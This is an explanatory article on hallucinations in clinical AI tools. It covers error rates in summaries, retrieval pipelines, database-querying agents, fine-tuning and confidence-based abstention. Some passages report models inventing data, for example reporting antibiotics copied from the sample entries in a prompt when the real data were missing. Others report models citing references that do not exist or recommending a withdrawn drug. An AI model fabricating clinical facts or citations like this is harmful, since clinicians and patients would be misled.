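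The mock consultations have a more basic difference from both hospital measurements: the software worked from a transcript of one conversation, without copied notes or stale results that could introduce errors. Doctors did the checking and counted sentences, which can contain more than one claim. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026), from a Japanese hospital that used the method of Asgari and colleagues, cautions against comparing its numbers directly with the 1.47% and 44%. Its summaries came from patient records, in another language and with another AI system.

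Some studies count whole responses instead. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%) from a tool for primary care in Africa. A response with four errors counts once, so the rate can be low even when the flawed responses contain many errors. The definition is also broader than Stanford's because it includes clinical inaccuracy. For example, reviewers marked it as a hallucination when the tool treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where that reading is unremarkable because the altitude is about 1,800 metres. Checking the answer against the patient's record would not have exposed that mistake. The tool also misread abbreviations, such as taking "FGC", for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

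The models also differ. ChatEHR chose among several models, while the mock consultation notes in the Japanese paper came from GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The same tools would probably score better with current models. A hospital choosing a tool today would learn more from testing two candidates on the same charts with the same checker than from comparing these published rates.

### From errors to harm

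An error rate counts a misdated physiotherapy visit the same as a missing penicillin allergy, so a high rate doesn't always mean high danger. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%, and only a third had no errors. But the errors' average score for potential harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

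Asgari and colleagues found a much larger share of serious errors, partly because they counted an error as major if it could change a patient's treatment, even if the change would do little damage. In both studies, hallucinations were a particular problem in the plan, the section that sets out the patient's next steps. In the notes from mock consultations, major hallucinations were also most common in that section.

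Stanford instructed its judge to grade the worst harm each summary could cause if a clinician used it unedited, on a scale from none to death. Shah and colleagues do not report the grades. Gao and colleagues used the same grading instructions for Scout, and no error was graded as moderate harm or worse. TechTarget reports a low potential for harm in another Stanford tool, which drafted hospital course summaries for 11 physicians over ten weeks.

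Doctors' documents contain errors too, and a newer study suggests they can be worse than AI drafts. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, describes a comparison of 645 discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4o mini with 649 written by clinicians, for patients at five London sites. Reviewers checked both against the full record. They gave 26.2% of the AI drafts a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. The gap was wider for follow-up plans and requested actions, at 26.8% against 51.5%.

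This is a striking result for a small, inexpensive model that was already old when the study appeared in November 2026, and it means that hospitals should not judge an AI tool's error rate against perfection. But the patients had stayed a median of three days, so the study offers little evidence about long, complicated charts, where the case for using AI is strongest and errors are probably more common. The reviewers also read documents about past admissions, and no clinician used the drafts in treatment.

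All of these harm scores are predictions of what an error might do if nobody caught it. None of the studies followed patients to find out whether an unsupported claim had led to a wrong dose, a missed diagnosis or an injury, so the actual harm is unknown. At Stanford's rate, ChatEHR's summaries would have contained roughly 17,000 unsupported claims in the twelve weeks after launch, if the judge counted correctly and the sample was typical. If one in a thousand of those claims had contributed to a harmful decision, there would have been 17 cases at one health system, and they could be hard to notice among thousands of patients who were already ill.

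Existing safety systems could easily miss cases like these. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they usually cannot see the AI tools their clinicians use, according to a white paper from Duke University (2026). ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026, according to Taylor's *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026).

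Staff complaints are a poor measure of how often these systems make things up. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users left feedback on its answers, and Scout's users rated 4.2% of its answers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that grew from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users. The volume of feedback fell as the tool became routine. Complaints could therefore decline while the error rate stayed the same, and users cannot report errors they don't notice.

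## How retrieval grounds answers, and where it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to prevent wrong answers by finding relevant passages in the patient's chart and adding them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. The passages can also come from guidelines, hospital policies and journal articles. Software can then link each statement in the answer to its source passage, which researchers call grounding, so that a doctor can check it.

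### From question to cited answer

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia wants a CT scan and asks, "Has this patient had a reaction to contrast dye?" Contrast dye makes blood vessels and organs stand out on the scan, and some patients are allergic to it. The only evidence in her chart is a line in a 2019 radiology note: "Urticaria after iohexol, settled with antihistamine." Urticaria means hives, and iohexol is a contrast dye.

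AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, built a search for patient notes from widely used components. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the notes into chunks of 512 tokens, or roughly a page each. An embedding model turns every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training has taught it to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. When the doctor's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the software measures how closely the question q and each chunk p point in the same direction:

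cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors leaves only their direction. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means the two have nothing in common. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The question is (1, 2), the hives note is (2, 3) and a physiotherapy note is (3, 0). The hives note scores 8/(√5 × √13), or 0.99, and the physiotherapy note scores 3/(√5 × 3), or 0.45. The hives note ranks first even though it shares no words with the question.

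However, texts with similar vectors can have different meanings. "Reaction to contrast" and "no reaction to contrast" may get nearly the same score because they concern the same subject, so the model still has to interpret the retrieved passages correctly.

The software also runs a keyword search. The standard formula, BM25, gives a chunk points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words add more points than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. This search would miss the 2019 note, but it is better at finding exact names. If the doctor had typed "iohexol", the keyword search would have found the right line directly, while the vector search might also have returned notes about other dyes.

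To merge the two lists, the software gives each chunk 1/(60 + r) points for its rank r in each list and adds the points. The constant 60 is conventional, and *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. A chunk that comes fourth in both lists scores 1/64 + 1/64, or 0.031, while one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016. The hives note, which only the vector search found, could therefore rank below a chunk that mentions a penicillin reaction and a planned scan with contrast.

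A reranking model then compares each shortlisted chunk with the question in more detail, finding the best match in the chunk for each token in the question and adding up the match scores. "Dye" can match "iohexol" and "reaction" can match "urticaria", which should move the hives note back up. The software keeps the top few chunks and sorts them by date so the language model can follow the order of events.

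The final prompt contains the hospital's instructions, the question and the selected chunks, each with a label and a date. A good answer would be "Yes, she had hives after iohexol in 2019", followed by the label of the radiology note, which the software turns into a link. A program can easily check whether a label is real. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, discarded any label that didn't match a supplied passage. But a real label can point to a passage that doesn't support the sentence.

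### Loading the whole record

Stanford's ChatEHR loads the part of the record the user selects, without searching it for relevant passages. The hives note therefore can't be lost in a ranking step, but it is left out if the user chooses a time range that starts in 2020.

If the software has to split a long selection from the chart, it might return "no reaction mentioned" for nine pieces and "hives in 2019" for the tenth. When the responses are combined, the hives finding has to outweigh the other nine, because a piece of the chart that doesn't mention a reaction is very weak evidence that the patient never had one.

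This approach uses a lot of text. In its first three months or so, ChatEHR processed more than 19 billion tokens in about 23,000 sessions, or some 800,000 per session. Shah and colleagues still put the cost at only $0.16 per query. Most answers arrived within 20 seconds, and the slowest took about 50, mostly to assemble the record. A more serious drawback is that the answers had no citations, so a doctor who doubted one had to find the note herself. The developers planned to add citations later.

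Models can answer more accurately from selected passages than from the whole record. Akinrele and colleagues asked four small models 1,000 questions about 100 patients, whose histories were synthetic conversations based on real hospital records. The histories averaged 35,000 tokens, and a search could supply passages totaling at most 7,000. On questions that the history could answer, the models averaged 63.1% correct with the best search method and 44.8% with the full history.

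Most of that gap came from models that couldn't handle the full text. Mistral gave valid answers to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it received the full history. Mistral and one other model also had context windows too small for the longer histories. For the two models whose windows could hold every history, the search was only about two percentage points better, but it used only a fifth of the text.

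The better method also depends on the question. AlMannaa and colleagues found that their search did better overall than loading all the notes, but worse on questions that required reasoning over a long period. The contrast question needs only one sentence, which a search can find. "How has her kidney function changed since the transplant?" needs dozens of results, and a search that returns the ten best matches may leave out the ones that show the trend. Both studies used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading models probably read long charts better.

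Loading only the latest notes is simpler than either method but risky. When Akinrele and colleagues did this, the model Qwen correctly answered 83.8% of questions whose evidence came from the last few hospital stays, but only 36.1% when the evidence was more than 20 stays back. With the best search, the latter figure rose to 61.1%.

### Letting the model query the database

Embedding models represent numbers poorly and may give nearly the same vector to a potassium of 3.5 and one of 5.3, so hospitals need another way to look up laboratory results. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) tested one at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. They gave GPT-4.1 small programs that fetch laboratory results, bacterial cultures, antibiotic treatments or basic patient details from the hospital's database. The programs were connected to the model through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's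 standard for linking models to outside tools. The model chose which program to run and for what dates, read the result and decided whether to run another.

The researchers took six tasks from the hospital infection control team's work and ran each one ten times per patient, on up to eight patients.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Latest body weight | All correct |
| Antibiotics in use when the team intervened | All correct |
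| White blood cell count nearest that date | 75 of 80 runs correct |
| Dates and bacteria of blood cultures | Bacteria all correct, but one patient's list included samples that were not blood |
| Creatinine clearance (kidney function) | Correct for all but one of seven patients |
| Days of vancomycin after blood cultures turned negative | Wrong in all ten runs for some patients |

The model always picked the right program. Its mistakes came from requesting the wrong date range or misreading the results, and most occurred in the task that combined two sets of dates. Eight patients are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern suggests giving date arithmetic to ordinary software, as Keio already did with the kidney function formula.

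When data were missing, the model sometimes invented them. The prompt showed the output format with the sample entries "CTRX" and "VCM", abbreviations for the antibiotics ceftriaxone and vancomycin. In one run, the antibiotic data were unavailable, and the model reported that the patient was receiving both drugs. All eight patients in the study had received vancomycin at some point, so that part of the answer may have been true, which would make the invention harder to catch.

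One of Keio's programs returns the patient's allergies, so it would answer the contrast question immediately if someone had entered the reaction in the allergy list. But none of the programs reads notes, so they would miss the line in the 2019 radiology note. The database was also a copy that the hospital refreshed every 24 hours, which is too slow for a question about this morning's potassium.

### The Saint-Luc assistant

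Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, combines several of these methods. Its assistant opens inside the Epic record and runs the open model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server, so patient data never leave the building. The server cost $400,000, but the hospital also uses it for other work.

In the system that Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe, every prompt includes the patient's age and sex, active allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunizations, along with the date and the doctor's role, whatever the question. Each clinical item carries the date it was recorded, so the model can account for entries that may be out of date. Including these facts every time is a sensible precaution because the assistant doesn't have to rely on a search to find an allergy.

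The software then adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents about the patient, stopping at 50,000 characters. If the doctor switches on the regional network, it also adds the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation letters and imaging reports from other providers. A reaction that another hospital described in 2019 could easily fall outside those ten.

For hospital procedures, the assistant uses a vector search over internal documents, mostly French PDF and Word files. The software doesn't extract their images or tables, so a dosing table would not reach the model. For medical literature, the model writes its own search query and picks three of the results to read. Every answer lists the sources consulted, which the doctor can open without leaving the record. But the list covers the whole answer, so the doctor still has to work out which document supports which sentence.

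During a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 physicians used the assistant daily. After the hospital opened it to all physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations between May 8 and October 13, 2025, and 561 of them used it at least once a week. These figures are good evidence that staff found the assistant useful, but not that its answers were right. Pilot users rated only 47 of 815 answers, 25 favourably and 22 unfavourably. Their most common reason for a bad rating was an omission. In the one hallucination they reported, the assistant said doctors were considering palliative care, which wasn't in the record but turned out to be true.

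### When the search misses

A search can miss evidence that the software never made searchable. At Saint-Luc, in one case the search missed pathology results that the hospital's system had not indexed correctly. The early Epic tool at UC San Diego read only three types of note, and the newer IP Insights drew on about 6% of the notes available.

Ordinary searches often return the wrong passages even when the right evidence is available. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined the results of medical literature searches for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a medical licensing exam. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages for each question, on average, contained anything needed for a good answer. For 31% of the questions, none did. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search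 returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one model used them in its answer.

How much a missed passage matters depends on what the model does next. Suppose the search finds the evidence for 90% of questions and the model then answers wrongly 3% of the time. When the search misses, the model guesses wrongly in 40% of cases and otherwise reports that it found nothing. The share of wrong answers is

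0.90 × 3% + 0.10 × 40% = 2.7% + 4.0% = 6.7%

More than half of the errors come from the tenth of questions where the search failed. Several improvements are possible:

| Change | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Halve the errors made when the evidence is found | 5.35% |
| Find the evidence for 95% of questions | 4.85% |
| Guess in only 10% of misses | 3.7% |

In this example, getting the model to report a miss helps more than halving the number of misses. Developers can encourage such reports with instructions or further training.

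The assumed 40% may be too optimistic for small models. Akinrele and colleagues included 286 questions with a false premise, which had no supported answer and should have been rejected. The four models averaged 14.8% on these questions with the full history and 33.5% with the best search method, so even then they went wrong on about two-thirds of them.

A high accuracy score can hide this weakness. If 3 patients in 100 have reacted to contrast dye, a system that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time but misses all three. A hospital testing its search should include enough patients who have had a reaction, and score those cases separately.

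### When the passage misleads

A passage can be relevant and still lead to the wrong answer. If an allergist tested the pneumonia patient in 2021 and found that she tolerated iohexol, a search that returns only the 2019 note gives an outdated warning. It is more dangerous to return only a 2017 note that she "tolerated contrast well", which was true then but stopped being reassuring in 2019. Sorting passages by date helps only if the search returns both the older and the newer note. A passage may also describe her mother's reaction, or a nurse may have recorded an allergy when the patient only felt the warmth that contrast dye normally causes.

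In Saint-Luc's pilot, the assistant used a worse document instead of a correct one. A letter described eye surgery on two different muscles, but the assistant reported that the surgeon had operated twice on the same muscle, a garbled version apparently taken from elsewhere in the chart. The doctor noted the error but still rated the answer favourably.

In other cases, the model has the right evidence and doesn't follow it. Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust but Verify* with drugs that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given a severe warning. They wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which one of these drugs looked like the best answer. These drugs included rofecoxib, an arthritis treatment that left the market in 2004 because of heart risks.

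Five open models first answered from memory, with error rates of 90% to 99%. The researchers then added software that extracted the drug's name from the draft answer and searched the web for withdrawals and safety alerts. If it found one, it made the model choose again, up to three times. Error rates fell to between 36% and 41%.

This is a large improvement, but the comparison changed two things at once. The first set of instructions told the models to finish by naming the correct option, while the second also let them reply that no option was safe. Some of the gain may have come from permission to decline. The test also counts drugs with a severe warning as errors, although doctors can still prescribe some of them.

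The live check left more than a third of answers wrong, and commercial models with web search failed in a similar way. In one case, ChatGPT-5.3 acknowledged that a drug was no longer on the market but recommended it anyway. The researchers tried only a few questions on these models, which newer versions have since replaced, so the examples can't show how often such errors happen. Multiple-choice questions may also make the errors more likely, because a model can treat them as an exam with one expected answer. Instead of relying on the model's judgment, a hospital could use ordinary software to block any drug on a list of withdrawn products.

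### Citations that don't support the answer

Clinicians may take a linked source as a sign that the claim has been checked. Kim and colleagues found that this trust is often misplaced. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, as were 43.0% of those cited by the small model Llama-3.1-8B. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that gave people 400 mg but did not examine whether the dose was safe.

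The models also added references that the search had not returned, which made up about 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. In a sample of these, the researchers could not confirm that 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's existed. Software can remove added references automatically by accepting only labels from the prompt, as Akinrele and colleagues did.

Statements with irrelevant citations are often true. Experts judged 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements with irrelevant citations to be factual, compared with 97.1% of those with relevant ones. The gap was wider for Llama, at 85.3% compared with 94.0%. An irrelevant citation is therefore only a weak sign of a false claim, at least with GPT-4o, but a doctor can't use it to verify the claim. A busy doctor who opens two links and finds nothing relevant may stop opening them.

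Citations to patient records were no more reliable. Akinrele and colleagues checked whether each answer cited the hospital stay that contained the evidence. Giving the models passages from a search instead of the full history raised the share of answers with at least one usable citation from 44.9% to 87.5%. But among answers that cited anything, the share of citations that pointed to a correct stay rose only from about 49% to about 56%.

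### Results with and without retrieval

*Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the clinical comparison most favourable to retrieval. It tested a small model, Llama 3.2 11B, on 100 invented requests for advice about contrast dye. A radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of the model's answers without retrieval and in none with it. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the model suggested 5 to 10 mL of dye on its own, and 22.5 to 30 mL, based on the child's weight, when its prompt included the guidelines.

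Zero errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the cases were tidier than real ones. Three commercial models without retrieval also made no such errors. The radiologist ranked all three above the small model with retrieval, so switching to a stronger model would have worked at least as well. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own computers may not be able to switch.

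A review by Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, puts the usual benefit of retrieval at 30% to 50% fewer hallucinations. It covers studies up to April 2025, only 11 of its 44 studies were of high quality, and they measured hallucination in different ways. More recent comparisons are less encouraging:

| Test | Model | Change with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-dye advice: answers with hallucinations | Llama 3.2 11B | 8% to 0% |
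| 2,019 dermatology records: recorded diagnosis ranked first | Llama-3.1-8B | Up 8.2 points |
| 200 medical questions: factual responses | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% to 38.5% |
| 200 medical questions: factual responses | GPT-4o | 68.0% to 62.0% |
| 1,278 published clinical cases: accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Down 5.0 points |

Every row except the one on contrast dye comes from Kim and colleagues, who used a standard search. In a broader comparison of five models, ten sets of biomedical questions and four search methods, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. The largest gains came when the search covered PubMed abstracts and experts had written the questions from such abstracts. On multiple-choice exams, retrieval lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 82.8% to between 77.3% and 80.9%, depending on what it searched. *Toward trustworthy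 diagnostic AI* cites a test on antibiotics to prevent heart infection in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two commercial models and left a third about the same.

Retrieval tends to help stronger models less and hurt them more. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar whose guideline collection held a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries. Retrieval still lowered answer quality, by 0.01 on the scoring scale for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model.

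One reason retrieval can fail to help is that strong models have already learned most of what is in textbooks, so the passages add little and can distract the model. Kim and colleagues looked at the facts that an answer needed but the search had failed to find. Llama included 46.7% of these facts when it answered without retrieval, but only 39.4% when it also had the retrieved passages. The irrelevant text seems to have led the model to leave out facts it would otherwise have included.

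Better scores can also come from the model's memory instead of the retrieved evidence. *RAG-X* (2026), a method for separating search errors from writing errors, found a gap of 14% between answers that looked successful and answers that the evidence supported. Unsupported answers to textbook questions may still be true, but without evidence the model can only guess about a particular patient.

These results are therefore a poor argument against retrieval from patient records. A model cannot learn from training that a particular patient had hives in 2019. The realistic alternatives to retrieval are loading the whole record or querying a database, and comparisons with loading full records either favour search slightly or depend on the question. Kim and colleagues also note that common tests rarely cover patients' own records, local protocols or newly changed guidelines, where retrieval has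 the most to offer.

Better searches recover much of the loss. Kim and colleagues had a model reason about each question before writing the search query, and trained a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. This beat the standard search for all nine models they tested. On the published cases, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.0 points higher than without retrieval, and GPT-5.4 scored only 1.0 point lower. But experts who reviewed a sample of Llama's answers still found 36.3% of the cited passages irrelevant. Reasoning before searching can also misdirect the search. In the case of a child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, the model first suspected parvovirus, searched for that and never found evidence for the right diagnosis.

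Hospitals may still want retrieval even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it lets staff trace advice to a guideline. The developers of the Zanzibar assistant kept it for that reason. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing the same model with and without retrieval on questions like those staff will ask, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search method or the document collection changes.

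## Tuning models and teaching them to decline

Unlike retrieval, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train an existing model further on selected examples to teach it medicine or a habit, such as admitting that a chart doesn't contain the answer. Fine-tuning works better for habits than for facts. Software can also make a model decline when its confidence is low, but current methods reject many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

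### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt and an approved answer, and training makes the words of that answer more probable. Preference training adds a second, worse answer to the same prompt. An invented pair for the pneumonia patient might look like this:

| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Record | Admitted with pneumonia. Allergic to penicillin. Potassium 3.5. |
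| Question | Has she ever smoked? |
| Preferred answer | The record does not say whether she has ever smoked. |
| Rejected answer | She has never smoked. |

Supervised training would use only the preferred answer, so the model would never learn that the tempting alternative is wrong. Direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, uses both answers and minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(g′/g) − ln(b′/b)])

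Here g and b are the probabilities that the original model gave to the good and bad answers, and g′ and b′ are the current model's probabilities for the same answers. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developers choose. At the start nothing has changed, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With β = 1, if the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

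The training set also needs charts that contain the answer. If every preferred answer were "the record does not say", the model could learn to reply that way to everything. For a chart that reads "smoked until 2015", the refusal should be the rejected answer.

Changing all of a model's parameters takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use low-rank adapters. The parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. The developers freeze each original matrix W and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product adjusts it:

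W′ = W + (α/r) × ABᵀ

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers can merge the adjustment into W after training, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2025), Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues used adapters to train Llama 3.1 8B to write discharge summaries. They trained about 84 million of its 8.1 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

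Fine-tuning is a poor way to store facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a tuned model answered up to 80% of questions correctly when they resembled its training data, but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect a fine-tuned model to memorize the hospital's policies, let alone its patient charts. Liao, Franco and colleagues add in *Med-HEAL* (2026) that guidelines and drug approvals soon change, and that repeated fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities.

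### Does medical tuning reduce hallucinations?

The most prominent evidence against medical tuning comes from *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models. (Kim, Jeong and colleagues are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who tested literature searches.)

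The seven tasks come from a test called Med-HALT. Three test reasoning: judging whether a suggested answer is right, noticing that none of the options is right, and recognizing a nonsensical question. The other four test memory of the medical literature, for example by giving an article's title and asking for its web address. A hospital agent would look that up, and none of the seven tasks involves finding facts in a patient's chart. The 25-point gap is therefore weak evidence about chart summaries.

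The researchers also tried adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question, which reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. But Liao and colleagues found that similar instructions helped some models and not others. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), models that reason before answering hallucinated slightly more often than the rest, at 68.7% against 64.7%. Many current models already reason step by step without the extra sentence, so adding it now probably does less.

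Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning, not missing knowledge. If that holds generally, training on more medical text would leave most errors in place. Heydari and Alavi urge caution because the figure comes from one study and one dataset. The choice of tasks probably raised the figure. Models had to put events from published case reports in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The reports supplied most of the facts, which left little room for errors of knowledge.

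Differences in size and age could explain much of the gap between general and medical models. The medical group included PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, which are based on Meta's early Llama models. The general models, from companies such as OpenAI and Google, were newer and probably far larger. Age isn't the whole explanation, because MedGemma, a medical model that Google released in 2025, scored only between 28.6% and 61.9%. But MedGemma has at most 27 billion parameters, so size could still account for its results.

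*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) compares models of similar size, mostly on medical exam questions:

| Model | Starting model and its release | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B (medical) | Llama, February 2023 | 57% |
| Meditron 7B (medical) | Llama 2, July 2023 | 56% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 21% |

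Size can't explain these differences, but age might, because the error rate falls with each newer starting model.

The fairest test compares a tuned model with an untuned one from the same family, but the results of such tests conflict. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. Tuning had made the model rely too heavily on the components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganizing its knowledge.

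MedGemma did better than Gemma 3, the model it was built from, in two studies. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, physicians rated 15.4% of answers from MedGemma 4B as inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for Gemma 3 4B. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* also found fewer hallucinations of every kind in MedGemma than in Gemma 3. Across all the models in that study, hallucination rates averaged 64% for medical models and 67% for general ones. The rates are so high because the researchers chose 131 questions that had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time, according to the published version. The three-point difference between the averages amounts to about four of those questions.

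Tests on medical images favour general models. *MedVH* found that medical models hallucinated more than general ones, even though they did better on standard medical tasks. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), MedGemma did worse than Qwen3-VL, a general model of the same size, on all five types of image. The two models come from different families, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

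Tuning a model to stay faithful to a chart looks more promising than teaching it medicine. Zeba and colleagues report that Hegselmann and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on discharge summaries free of hallucinations. The tuned model made substantially fewer factual errors while preserving the clinical content.

Zeba and colleagues claim a similar benefit for their own Llama model, which they tuned on about 21,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Two clinicians judged 97 of 104 new summaries consistent with the patients' records. But the researchers don't report results for the untuned Llama on the same charts, so the study doesn't show whether tuning reduced hallucinations. Training was also erratic, and the model's prediction error was higher at the last recorded step than at the first.

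The team paired the model with a separate program that checks each statement in a summary against the record. The program's published scores imply that 944 of 3,786 statements, about a quarter, lacked support, and that it caught 656 of them. So many unsupported statements are hard to reconcile with 97 of 104 summaries being consistent, unless the clinicians judged whole summaries much more leniently than single statements.

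### Using past mistakes without retraining

Liao and colleagues' method, Med-HEAL, puts examples of earlier mistakes in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. To collect the mistakes, they had BioMistral answer 962 questions about real discharge summaries. GPT-4o compared the answers with clinician-verified ones and marked 348 as wrong. For example, when asked whether a patient's haemoglobin had improved between two dates, BioMistral correctly reported a rise from 9.0 to 11.6 but concluded that the level had not improved.

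The model first answers a new question without help. It then looks for the most serious error in its answer and keeps the answer if it finds none. Otherwise, the software searches the collection for the patient whose discharge summary is most similar. The model writes a new answer using a description of its error and the correct answer from the earlier case. Finally, it checks the revision and goes back to the original if the revision seems worse.

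| Model | Correct at first | Correct with Med-HEAL |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3% | 98.0% |

The gains for BioMistral and Qwen3 could be due to chance. The researchers also adjusted all these figures for GPT-4o's marking errors, using a sample in which human reviewers had found only 13 wrong answers, too few to measure gains of one or two points reliably. DeepSeek's nine-point gain is more convincing.

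Most of the benefit seems to come from asking the model to criticize its answer. Adding past cases to the prompt without this step barely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Adding a case also puts facts about another patient in the context window, where the model could mix them up with the current patient's.

BioMistral, the only medical model of the five, couldn't carry out the procedure. It failed to point out its own mistakes and often produced unrelated biomedical text, which the researchers think it picked up during fine-tuning. Its context window of about 4,000 tokens also left little room for instructions after a long discharge summary. For models that can follow the steps, the main drawback is time, since a corrected answer takes four model calls instead of one.

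### Declining when confidence is low

Having a model recheck a guess may not reveal the mistake. Another option is to estimate how likely each answer is to be right and withhold the doubtful ones. *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (Song, Jeong and Sung, 2025) introduces TrustEHRAgent, an agent that does this. It runs on GPT-4.1-mini and answers questions by writing short programs that query a database of patient records.

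At each step, the agent rates its confidence in the program it has just written from 0 to 10. When it has an answer, a second prompt gives the same model the question, the steps with their ratings, and the answer, and asks for an overall grade from 0 to 4. The software doesn't use the grade directly. It reads the probability that the model assigned to each possible grade i and calculates a weighted average:

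C = [0×P(0) + 1×P(1) + 2×P(2) + 3×P(3) + 4×P(4)] / 4

If the model gives 50% probability to grade 4, 30% to grade 3 and 20% to grade 2, then C is (2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4)/4, or 0.825. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 would give the answer, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would decline.

One question for the agent was what "ac embl internl jug vein" stands for. It means a blood clot in the internal jugular veins, the large veins of the neck. The agent searched a medical dictionary, then procedure codes, then the separate words, and its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.40. Its final score was 0.499, and the agent declined to answer. The refusal withheld no useful answer because the searches had found nothing to report.

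Song and colleagues measure this trade-off with "hallucination-controlled accuracy at k%" (HCAcc@k%), the largest share of all questions that an agent can answer correctly while keeping at least k% of its answers right. An agent that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right meets an 80% requirement, and its score at that level is 40%. Declined questions count against the score, so an agent can't do well by refusing nearly everything.

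The researchers tested 580 questions on MIMIC-III and 580 on eICU, another public database of intensive-care records. They report only the correct answers, but the definition sets limits on the rest. If 44.23% of questions got correct answers and at least 70% of the answers given were right, then at most 44.23 × 30/70, or 19%, got wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, the results are:

| Database and requirement | Right | Wrong | Declined |
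|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, answer everything | 621 | 379 | 0 |
| MIMIC-III, 70% of answers right | 442 | At most 190 | At least 368 |
| MIMIC-III, 90% of answers right | 33 | At most 4 | At least 964 |
| eICU, answer everything | 598 | 402 | 0 |
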